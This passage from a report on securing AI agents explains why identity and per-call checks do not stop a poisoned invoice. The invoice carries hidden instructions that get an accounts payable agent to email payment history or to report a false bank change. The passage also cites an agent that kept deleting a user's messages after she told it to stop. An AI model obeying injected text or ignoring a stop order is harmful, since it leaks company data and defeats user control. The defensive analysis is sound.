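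When the sub-agent requests an order, the ledger checks the token's signature, expiry, audience and rights, and then the proof that the caller holds the key. Under the token exchange standard, the ledger must base its decision only on the subject and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed only as a record. If hidden text in the invoice causes the sub-agent to request every supplier's bank details, the ledger refuses the request.

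OAuth does not enforce the intersection rule. The authorization server's policy determines what a new token allows, so a server with a careless policy could return a token with more rights than the one it received. Two newer specifications would help. Rich Authorization Requests replace broad permissions such as "read ledger" with structured descriptions that can name a single supplier. Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, are meant to carry the context of a request through a chain of people and agents so that authority shrinks at each handover.

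The task's limit is the hardest of the three to set. A company knows its clerks' rights and can write down an agent's, but a person or program has to turn "find out why this bill is so high" into a list of permissions. If the model does it, a hijacked agent can describe its task too broadly and get every permission that the clerk and the agent share. It would be safer for the clerk to pick a supplier and a type of task from a form, and for ordinary code to derive the permissions. That works for invoices, which resemble one another, but less well for an agent that investigates open-ended problems.

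### NIST's agent identity project

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for a project on agent identity. The center asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

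Several of their other questions are just as open:

- Should an agent's identity be fixed, or should it change with each task?
- Should it depend on particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries?
- If an agent combines data from several sources, how sensitive is the result, and may the user see it?
- How can an agent convey the intent behind an action?
- How can an organization tie an agent's action to a human's authorization, and log both so that nobody can tamper with the record?
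- Which controls prevent prompt injection, and which limit the damage afterwards?

The intersection rule has a gap when data is combined. It tests one right at a time, so it doesn't stop an agent from reading several permitted documents and working out from them something its user should not know. In Anthropic's example, an agent pieced together people's salaries this way.

Booth and colleagues propose five areas of work: identifying agents, authorizing them, delegating access to them, logging their actions and tracking their data flows. The last area goes beyond ordinary identity management. It would involve recording where prompts and other inputs came from, so that a policy could take their origin into account before an agent acts.

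The project covers agents that do office work, analyze security data or develop software inside an organization. It leaves out retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions using documents the system fetches, and models that work from their training data alone. It also leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first. The accounts payable agent is therefore covered, but not a supplier's agent that writes to the accounts payable agent's mailbox.

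The concept paper received over 600 formal responses, according to the description of *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a conference talk by Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper. In response to the question about fixed or changing identities, SpruceID, a digital identity software company, separates identity from permissions. Its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) recommends a lasting identity, which auditors can follow, and short-lived permissions for each task or session. The company also objects to asking a human to approve a new OAuth connection for every interaction. It would grant permissions programmatically and send a request to a human, or to an agent that a human has authorized, only when an agent needs more permissions than it has.

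SpruceID argues that OAuth, SPIFFE, SCIM and OpenID Connect (a login standard built on OAuth) do not fully cover chains of delegation or let a service verify permissions offline. It proposes adding signed credentials that the agent carries in a digital wallet, a product SpruceID sells. But it also suggested a fair test, in which the NCCoE would build both versions and compare their security, scalability and running costs.

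In its reply to NIST's separate consultation on agent security, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, described a mismatch between the detailed answers that agents expect from identity systems and the systems that organizations have deployed. The US government has the same problem. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, federal agencies still had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

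NIST has so far produced explanations and plans but no working example. It has released a summary of the comments, and in October it followed the August post with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper had "AI". According to the page, the project is still soliciting comments, and a draft project description will follow. The practice guide that NIST promised in the concept paper, with example designs built in its laboratories, will therefore probably not appear soon.

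### Recognizing another organization's agents

Companies already have to deal with agents they do not run. The tokens above work because the ledger and both agents rely on one authorization server, but a supplier's agent would have no account there. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (November 2026) designed and tested a way for organizations to verify each other's agents without a common authority.

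Each organization runs its own certificate authority, which issues certificates to its agents. Two organizations that want to work together exchange the public keys of their authorities. When an agent from the first sends a request to the second, the receiving side puts it through several checks, all in ordinary code outside the model:

1. The identity check verifies that the agent signed the request with its private key. The agent's identifier is a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its public key, so an attacker cannot simply choose someone else's identifier.
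2. The trust check verifies that a recognized authority issued the certificate, that this authority vouched only for its own organization, and that nobody has revoked the certificate or let it expire.
3. The attestation check compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt (the developers' standing instructions) with an approved version.
4. The policy check applies fixed rules to each of the agent's database calls. One rule lets organizations read each other's records but not change them.

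A signed log then records each allowed action. Attestation matters because an agent's key and certificate stay the same when someone replaces its model or edits its instructions, so the first two checks would not detect the change.

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organizations, each with five agents modeled on university offices such as admissions and financial aid. They wrote 14 attacks and ran each in five wordings on five models, three times per combination. A panel of five models judged whether the system had stopped each attempt. The researchers started with no defenses and added the checks one at a time. The table gives the percentage of attempts stopped for nine of the attacks.

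| Attack | No defenses | All four checks |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials asks for a student's grades | 20 | 100 |
| Impostor presents a stolen or forged certificate | 53 | 100 |
| Someone swaps the agent's model | 0 | 100 |
| Someone replaces a tool with a poisoned version | 79 | 100 |
| Someone edits the agent's system prompt | 27 | 100 |
| Attacker resubmits a transaction that has already gone through | 15 | 75 |
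| One organization tells another to change its own records | 15 | 71 |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31 | 32 |
| Hidden instruction in the advising notes (prompt injection) | 51 | 52 |

Overall, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43 to 84 percent. That average includes some values for three attacks that the researchers inferred from how the checks work. For the other 11 attacks, which they ran at every stage, the share rose from 40 to 80 percent. Normal tasks succeeded 92 percent of the time with the checks and 91 percent without them, and the checks added about 174 microseconds per request.

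The perfect scores mostly confirm that the code works as written. An expired certificate, for example, fails a date check whichever model is running. The weaker results are more informative about agents. The rule against changing another organization's records works only if the agent uses the database's write function. The rule against repeated transactions works only if the agent includes the transaction number, which some models left out. The system can't distinguish improperly combining data from two offices from a legitimate task that needs both, so it flags the activity for review and lets it through.

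The experiment also differs from conditions at two real companies. All eight organizations ran inside one program, the attacks involved only two of them, and the models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small and old by late 2026. Four of the five judges were also among the models being tested. Scores moved by 10 to 25 points even for attacks that no check addressed, so small differences in the table mean little.

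Attestation is the newest and least tested part of the design. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, the caller's machine sends a signed report of what its agent is running, and the receiving organization compares it with the approved version. The experiments used a simpler check, within the same program, on the agent that received the request. An attacker who controlled a supplier's machine could send a false report, and the released software could not detect it. Hardware that independently measures the running software would help, but the researchers have not built this.

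### What a valid identity proves

Suppose the paper supplier's invoice contains hidden instructions for the accounts payable agent to look up the supplier's earlier payments and email them to a stranger. The agent requests the payments from the ledger. Its certificate is current, its signature matches its key, and its token correctly names the clerk, the agent and the supplier. The ledger releases the records because the credentials prove which software is calling and for whom.

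Nothing in them shows whose instructions the model is following. An extra field for the agent's intent, which Booth and colleagues asked about, would not help if the model filled it in, since a hijacked model could give a harmless reason. Attestation does not help either, because it covers the instructions the developers wrote, and the attacker's text arrives later, in the data.

In Nguyen and Husain's prompt injection test, identity checks made little difference to whether the attack succeeded. The outcome depended on the model: two of the five never resisted the hidden instruction, while another resisted it 93 percent of the time. The researchers treat prompt injection as a separate problem that their design does not try to solve.

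Giving the agent its own identity can still reduce the damage. SpruceID compares prompt injection to holding a fake face or fingerprint up to a sensor, where designers expect some fakes to get through and limit what happens next. The hijacked agent could have read 40 suppliers' records and edited their contact details with the clerk's login, but its own token only lets it read part of one supplier's file for 15 minutes. That may be all the attacker wanted, however, and the log will attribute the theft to the agent, working for the clerk, with no record of the invoice.

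## Checking every action an agent takes

An ordinary access token can let the accounts payable agent send email for the next 15 minutes, but it does not distinguish between asking a supplier for a missing order number and sending the company's payment records to a stranger. To tell these apart, the company has to check each message, including its recipient and contents, before it goes out.

### From the login to the tool call

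Conventional access control restricts who may log in and which data they may open. Once an employee has access, the company relies on that person's judgment about what to do with the data. The company has less reason to rely on an agent's judgment, so it also needs rules for what the agent does after gaining access. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes this as a move from access control to "action control", which applies when the agent acts.

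In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) propose authorizing every tool call separately, including calls that only read data. They point out that a credential check alone is not enough, because the user who sets a task, the model that picks an action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different parties. Their proposal and zero trust's check on each request both apply an old security principle called complete mediation.

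Checking at this point also has practical advantages. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) note in their paper on *Progent*, a system that controls agents' privileges, that an agent affects the outside world only through tool calls. Ordinary code can compare a structured call with a rule, which it cannot reliably do with the model's free-text reasoning.

The check has to run outside the model, because a model that has read a rule may still break it. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested a small open-weight model as a customer service agent for a simulated airline. The model had the airline's policy in its instructions and nobody was attacking it, but 66.3 percent of its calls that changed something broke the policy (36.8 percent on a more lenient reading of the rule about asking customers to confirm). When ordinary code enforced the rules, the share fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent. A stronger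 model would probably have broken fewer rules, but the company would still have been relying on it to comply.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent with access to her real inbox to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting her messages anyway and did not stop when she told it to. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, has a category for those that still work this way, with no known enforcement, so the user depends on the agent's best effort.

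### One call through the gateway

Suppose a clerk picks an invoice from the paper supplier and tells the accounts payable agent to pay it. The agent reads the invoice, checks the ledger and gets ready to propose a payment. The call then goes through five steps:

1. The model outputs a call to the payment tool, with a payee, an amount and a bank account. So far this is only text.
2. A gateway, which serves as the policy enforcement point, intercepts the call. If the tools use MCP, the gateway can be a proxy: the agent's software connects to it as if it were the tool server.
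3. The gateway sends the policy decision point the facts it needs. The agent's and the clerk's identities come from the token, the task from the company's record of what the clerk assigned, and the tool and arguments from the call.
4. The decision point answers "allow", "ask" or "deny". The gateway forwards an allowed call to the tool. If the answer is "ask", it holds the call until a human decides. If the answer is "deny", it returns an error with a reason, so that the agent can try something else.
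5. The gateway logs the call, the decision, the rule behind it and the name of anyone who approved it.

Companies can use an existing specification for the exchange in the third and fourth steps. NIST points to AuthZEN, from the OpenID Foundation, which covers communication between enforcement points and decision points.

A gateway protects only the tools behind it. Shi and colleagues offer Progent both as a proxy and as a code library. The proxy works with an existing agent without changes to its code, but it can't check tools built into the agent. The library covers those too, but a developer has to add it to the agent. In either case, the ledger and the mail server should refuse requests that bypass the check, because an agent that can run its own commands may otherwise reach them directly.

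### A policy for the accounts payable agent

For the task of paying one invoice, the company's policy might look like this:

```
DENY   any call         if the user is not an accounts payable clerk

ALLOW  read_mail        if mailbox = "invoices"

ALLOW  query_ledger     if supplier = task.supplier

ALLOW  send_email       if recipient = ledger.email(task.supplier)
                        and template = "missing information"

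ASK finance manager
       propose_payment  if payee = task.supplier
                        and account = ledger.account(task.supplier)
                        and amount <= ledger.debt(task.supplier)

DENY   everything else
```

The agent requests the paper supplier's orders from the ledger, and the gateway allows the call because the supplier matches the task. The agent then proposes to pay the supplier $1,840 into the account on file. The payee, account and amount all pass, so the gateway holds the payment for the finance manager.

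In the third case, the supplier has changed banks and printed the new account number on its invoice. The agent proposes a payment to that account, and the gateway denies it because the ledger still has the old one. The invoice is genuine, but the gateway cannot distinguish it from a forged invoice with a criminal's account number. A clerk has to call the supplier on a known phone number and update the ledger before the agent can try again. The delay seems justified because a payment sent to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.

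The policy works because the values it compares against come from the clerk and the ledger, not from the model. If the agent could edit suppliers' bank details, it could change the ledger first and then make a payment that passes every test.

### Old decisions and unapproved tools

Checking every call takes effort, so some systems check once and store the answer. In the customer support scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access when the system starts. After an attacker takes over the component, the support agent still relies on the stored decisions, so the attacker can reach account management functions that should have required a new check each time.

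The agencies call the stored answer a stale "allow" decision. They recommend making a new decision for each request, having agents prove their identity again before every privileged call, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when agents need them. But each new check applies the same policy, so if the company's policy allowed the scheduling component to manage accounts, the decision point would still approve each of the attacker's requests.

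An agent's choice of tools also needs to be controlled. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Attackers can publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's, and agents tend to pick tools with persuasive descriptions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend keeping an approved list of tools and versions and verifying it regularly. They also warn that an incomplete or outdated list can give an agent too much access.

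Yan had a Claude model label 120 tools by what they could do, such as spending or deleting, and compared the labels with those of human reviewers. In a simulation, rules that used the model's labels to block one kind of action at a time let through 14 percent of the tools they should have stopped and blocked 4 percent of the tools they should have allowed. The test did not include tools with deceptive descriptions. Yan concludes that the labeling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

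### When nobody can list an agent's needs in advance

A short, fixed policy suits invoices, but other tasks are less predictable. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user tells an agent to do whatever a certain email asks. The agent learns only after opening the email that it must summarize recent messages and post the summary on Slack, so it now legitimately needs more rights. But one of those messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox, so a request for rights the agent should not have can also arrive by email.

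Designers have tried writing the rules by hand, having a model derive them, and letting the agent request more permissions as it works. Many test their systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. It plants an attacker's instructions in the data that tools return, then records whether the agent completes the user's task and whether the attack succeeds.

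*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) put an agent in a compartment enforced by seL4, a small operating system kernel. Handwritten rules limited the agent to the functions its current task needed. On AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, attacks succeeded 6 to 7 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 percent without the restriction. The agent tried 2,095 calls to functions it was not allowed to use, and the kernel blocked them all. The attacks that still succeeded probably used functions the task needed, since an agent allowed to make one payment can use the same function to pay someone else.

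This is close to a best case, because the researchers took each list of functions from AgentDojo's own model solutions and treated it as what a careful author would grant. An administrator has no such solutions to copy and would have to write a new list for every kind of task.

Yu and colleagues reduce this work by starting from a company's existing policy document. In NOMOS, a model turns the document into rules once, before the agent starts, and ordinary code then enforces them. The model's first attempts were often unusable. For example, it turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools needed to authenticate the user. Automatic checks for such faults repaired or rejected 37 percent of the proposed rules for an airline and 13 percent of those for a shop.

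Companies usually grant permissions by job because nobody has time to reset an employee's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, which a model can use to work out the permissions for each task when someone assigns it.

Progent does this with a model that reads the user's request and the list of tools before any outside data comes in. The model writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new policy. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

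A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. Any other change needs approval. In the Slack example, Progent can limit messages to the user's own account by itself once the agent has looked up that account. It cannot add the right to send email by itself, even if the attacker's text has fooled the model that writes the rules.

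With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that the agent completed 76.3 percent of its tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 79.4 percent without Progent. Under attack, it completed 61.3 percent with Progent and 54.0 percent without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools that closely resembled legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that only persuade the agent to choose a different hotel, which Progent does not try to prevent.

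Yu and colleagues ran Progent again on the banking tasks, with a smaller open-weight model in both roles, and compared it with NOMOS.

| Defense | Attack success rate | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

Two tasks accounted for 12 of the 16 attacks that got past Progent. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill "like last month", and in the other, to pay the bill in a file. Neither request named the recipient's account, so a policy derived from the request could not specify it, and the attacker's account number passed. NOMOS applied a general rule from the bank's policy document that allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before. That rule stopped the attacks, but it also blocked the legitimate payment for the bill in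 the file. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent an injected payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rule permits.

NOMOS's developers ran this comparison themselves. The banking set has only 16 tasks, so the difference between the two systems in ordinary work could be chance. The bill-paying failures are more informative because they come from details missing in the user's request, which even a better model could not reliably fill in without reading data that an attacker may control.

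The added delay depends mostly on how often a system consults a model. NOMOS takes microseconds per decision. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt an alternative in which a model reviews every call that changes something, the simulations took 74 percent longer. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents a competing system, measured a latency of 4.26 seconds per run for Progent. That test used policies written once per agent, so it probably understates the delay when a model writes a new policy for every task. Progent also preserved 93.7 percent of legitimate work on one of *Agent-Sentry*'s test sets but only 69.2 percent on another, so the loss varies a good deal with the tasks.

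An agent can also start with few rights and request more as needed. Gemini CLI and Codex, two coding agents, ask the user to approve a specific extension of their rights, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Progent can work this way too, and only 6 percent of its policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. In a setting that approved all of these automatically, the attack success rate was 1.0 percent. The rate fell to zero when a human reviewed the first policy and every extension.

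That zero depends on the reviewer, and many users are less careful than the one Shi and colleagues assumed. Their assumed user had strong security awareness, would never grant unrestricted use of the payment tool, and would reject a malicious address.

None of these checks cover what an agent tells its user. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested another enforcement system, FORGE, on AgentDojo and reported 10 successful attacks out of 4,745 with one policy and 12 with another. In every successful attack, the agent recommended the attacker's business in its final answer, which requires no tool call.

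### Human approval and consent fatigue

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a human to approve actions such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They would also hold any request to delete logs until a human has reviewed it. The organization should rate actions in advance by likely impact, probability and reversibility to decide which ones need approval. The accounts payable agent clearly needs approval to make payments, but not to look up ledger entries.

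NIST warns that asking people to approve every action leads to consent fatigue, in which they click "allow" just to keep the work moving. It compares this to an attack in which a criminal with a stolen password sends the owner repeated login prompts until the owner approves one. An approval given this way is weak evidence of what the person wanted, so it also loses its value as a record of responsibility.

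Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the coding agent's permission prompts. That rate alone proves little, because most of the commands are harmless. So Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

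An automated check by another model blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product in support of a decision to make that check the default, and the testers were not risking their own files. It is harder to attribute the drop over a session to these test conditions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check in which a model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for a bad action. In an earlier test, the checking model blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary calls and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses, it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. If it blocks three calls in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a human. Anthropic does not consider the check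 a replacement for careful human review of critical systems.

People can do better than the coding testers did. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately blocked 59.6 percent of those 7 actions. The sessions were short, and every prompt described the action in plain language.

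Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less. They had chosen "ask" for 81 percent of their rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the excessive actions, compared with 40 percent among participants who judged every action. The assignment was not fully random, because some later recruits all went into the standing-rules group. Still, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and having written the rule may make people more relaxed about the answer.

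Uninformative approval prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that software practitioners often keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or deadline pressure rather than because they have come to trust the agent. The study recommends that prompts show whether the user can undo an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that links a request to the agent's earlier actions so the reviewer can judge their combined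 effect.

Another response is to ask for approval less often, and of something larger, such as a whole plan. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they are shown but only 3 percent of individual approval prompts. Users do seem to read the plans, though they may reject many because they dislike the approach, not because they have noticed a danger. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce fatigue. Devin, a coding agent, asks users to approve its plan and later the finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*.

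Approving a plan helps only if the plan is specific and the gateway refuses calls outside it. A clerk who approves "pay this morning's invoices" before the agent has opened them has approved whatever account numbers they contain. It would be safer for the agent to read the invoices first and then give the finance manager a single list of payees, amounts and accounts, with any mismatch against the ledger at the top. The gateway would release only the payments on the approved list, and the manager would make one decision instead of thirty.

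## How prompt injection passes zero-trust checks

The policy for the accounts payable agent limits its email to one standard request for missing information. Suppliers ask about many other things, and the clerks would soon want the agent to answer them. If the company relaxes this rule, the agent could write its own text but send it only to the supplier's address in the ledger. It would keep its own identity and short-lived tokens, and the gateway would still check every call. An attacker could then get payment records out of the company even if the gateway applied the policy correctly to every call.

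### A poisoned invoice

The attacker first breaks into the paper supplier's mail account. Fraudsters frequently hack a real supplier's systems and send invoices from its legitimate address, according to *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. The attacker takes a genuine invoice and adds text that a clerk will overlook but the model will read. The text is meant to make the agent include the company's payment history with this supplier in its reply, which the attacker can read in the supplier's mailbox. Knowing what the company owes and when it usually pays would help the attacker pose as the supplier later and ask for payment into a new account.

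A clerk notices that the invoice total is higher than the order total and asks the agent to find out why and reply to the supplier. The agent opens the invoice, looks up the supplier's orders and earlier payments, and sends a reply that includes the payment history.

| Check | What it establishes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sender authenticated | The message came from the supplier's own mail system and carries its valid signature | Pass |
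| Channel encrypted | Nobody read or altered the message on its way between the two mail servers | Pass |
| Read permitted | The agent may open the invoices mailbox and look up this supplier's orders, debts and payments | Pass |
| Agent's identity valid | The certificate is current, the token names the right clerk and agent, and the model and its standing instructions match the approved version | Pass |
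| Outgoing action permitted | The recipient is the supplier's address on file | Pass |

All five checks gave the correct result. The message came from the supplier's account, and the agent was allowed to read the records and write to that address. A legitimate invoice would have passed the same five checks and produced much the same log. Shorter-lived tokens or stronger encryption would not change the outcome.

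The original template rule would have stopped this email but not an attacker with a different aim, because the gateway does not check what the agent tells the clerk. Hidden text could lead the agent to report that the supplier has changed banks and that someone has already confirmed the new account. If the clerk believes this and updates the ledger without phoning the supplier, the next payment to the attacker's account will match the ledger and pass the policy.

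Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call an agent in this state a "hijacked authorized agent". They study agents on supercomputers that many research groups share, and propose a monitoring system for them called AEGIS. By their definition, such an agent has the full credentials and privileges of a legitimate user. Authentication blocks a rogue agent without credentials, and authorization limits what a deliberately hostile agent can do. A hijacked agent passes both. Li and colleagues give it four properties:

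- It inherits all of its user's credentials, so it has no need to seek further rights.
- It can reach the data of every project its user works on.
- Its jobs, file use and network traffic look like its normal work.
- It can send data out through its encrypted connection to the language model, which the organization has approved and does not inspect.

The accounts payable agent lacks the first two properties, because its token covers only one supplier's records and excludes most of the clerk's rights. Li and colleagues' claim that access controls permit everything the user can do is therefore too strong for an agent with its own narrow identity. But the agent still has the other two properties, which are enough for the theft, because its behavior looks normal and email gives it an approved way to send data out.

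### Four assumptions behind the checks

The five checks rest on assumptions that hold reasonably well for employees and conventional software.

One assumption behind zero-trust checks is that whoever holds a credential is the author of the request. Here the agent holds the credential, but the attacker came up with the idea of sending the payment history. The attacker never asks the ledger for anything, so no policy decision point evaluates the attacker. An employee can break this assumption too, by believing a forged email from the boss. But an employee may find the request odd and phone someone, and can usually explain afterwards where it came from. A company can't rely on the agent to do the same, because the attacker has taken it over.

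Another assumption is that data is inert once a program has read it. SQL injection shows that this was never entirely true of conventional software, but programmers could fix the faulty program. With an agent, reading an invoice changes what the agent does next even when all of its software works as designed. Access control can establish that the agent may read the invoice and stop unauthorized people from reading or changing it, but it does not protect the agent from the invoice's contents.

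Many systems also judge requests one at a time. Looking up the payment history is harmless if the data stays inside the company, and writing to the supplier is harmless if the message contains nothing confidential. The damage comes when the agent looks up the history and then emails it to the supplier. The contextual engine that Rose and colleagues prefer would take the earlier requests into account, but it looks for unusual patterns, such as a personnel officer who suddenly opens 100 records. Here the requests would involve one invoice, one supplier and one reply, as the clerk asked. To detect the theft, the engine would have to track whether text from the ledger had ended up in the email.

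The last assumption is that a compromise shows up in signals about identity or devices. An attacker who steals a password may log in from a strange place, and one who takes over a laptop usually leaves software on it. The poisoned invoice changes neither the machine nor the model. The attacker's text is in the context window while the agent works on the task and is gone afterwards, unless the agent saved a note. An investigator who examines the server the next day may find nothing wrong. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. David C also recommends paying attention to failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right, but no call fails in the invoice example.

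### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The company could avoid this if the model treated the invoice only as information. The comparison with SQL injection helps explain why nobody can guarantee that it will.

A parameterized query protects a database without having to recognize attacks. If someone types a valid command into a supplier search, the database looks for a supplier with that name and finds none. David C points to a similar remedy in hardware, where some ARM processors tag areas of memory by purpose and enforce the separation.

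Developers who build on language models combine their own instructions and someone else's text in a single prompt. David C objects that they then treat the model's answer as if a firm boundary had separated the two. Researchers are trying to detect injected text, train models to prioritize developers' instructions, and mark which passages are data. David C sees all three as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. These methods can make a successful attack less likely, but he advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

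The accounts payable agent also cannot ignore every request in a supplier's message, because its job is to act on them. An invoice gives the amount to pay, the due date and the reference number, and the covering email may ask for a copy of the order. A supplier might also ask for a list of the payments it has received this year so that it can check its own books. This ordinary request is very close to what the attacker wants. Whether the agent should comply depends on who is asking and what the company allows, and the model cannot determine either from the wording.

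Google ran into a related problem when it searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for prompt injections. Most of the early matches were harmless. Many came from research papers, security articles and teaching material about prompt injection, which can contain the same words as a real attack.

A better-trained model may resist nearly every injection attempt. People also read instructions and information with the same eyes, and most people do not obey every sentence they read. But the comparison with SQL rules out a guarantee, which matters because an attacker who fails today can send another invoice tomorrow. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, similarly writes that prompt injection is not a problem one can "solve" and then leave behind.

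David C concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and he expects a wave of attacks like that of SQL injection if they do not design for prompt injection from the start. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. It took a decade of break-ins and leaks to produce better defaults.

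### Hardy's compiler

The confused deputy problem is older than SQL injection. Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in a directory called SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user entered the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

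Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to put their output there. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. By then, Tymshare's rule for when a program could open a file contained 14 "ands" and "ors". Hardy also notes that the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written, and became dangerous when the staff later gave the compiler an extra right.

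The problem, he argues, is that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the user who ran it and another from Tymshare, and it could not indicate which one it was using to open a file. Tymshare first added a way for programs to "switch hats", so that the compiler could open the debugging file on the user's authority alone. This would have saved the billing records, but some programs needed more than two hats, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files.

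Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. Under this design, the compiler holds a capability for its statistics file, and the user gives it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to change the billing file has no capability for that file and so can't pass one to the compiler, and typing the file's name grants no access.

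Part of this remedy works well for agents. *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, from Eftsure, which sells protection against payment fraud, describes an agent that can change suppliers' bank details as a confused deputy, because it passes the permission check using a right it is supposed to have. Under Hardy's approach, the payment tool would not accept account numbers. When the clerk selects an invoice, the software would give the agent a reference to that supplier's record, and the tool would pay only into the account stored there. A criminal's account number in the invoice would then not change where the payment goes. The policy in the previous section gets a similar result by comparing the agent's arguments with the ledger.

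The other part does not carry over to agents. The compiler's programmers decided in advance which file was for statistics and which was for debugging output, and no user could change that by typing a file name. An agent's model makes such choices while it works, after reading the attacker's text. In the poisoned invoice case, the agent legitimately holds references to the payment history and the supplier's address, and the hidden text gets it to use them together. Hats would not help either, since a hijacked model could label its actions as the clerk's. Capabilities reduce what a hijacked agent can touch, but the model still chooses what to do with the rest. This is why David C calls the model "inherently" confusable, whereas programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy.

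He recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of a given party while it processes text from that party, a simple rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule deals with the problem at the right point, because it limits the agent according to whose words it has read. It is also severe, since a supplier cannot query the company's ledger or propose a payment, and the accounts payable agent could do neither after opening an invoice. The company would have to split the job, perhaps by having one model copy the amounts from the invoice into a fixed form and leaving the rest to software that never reads the supplier's text.

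### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

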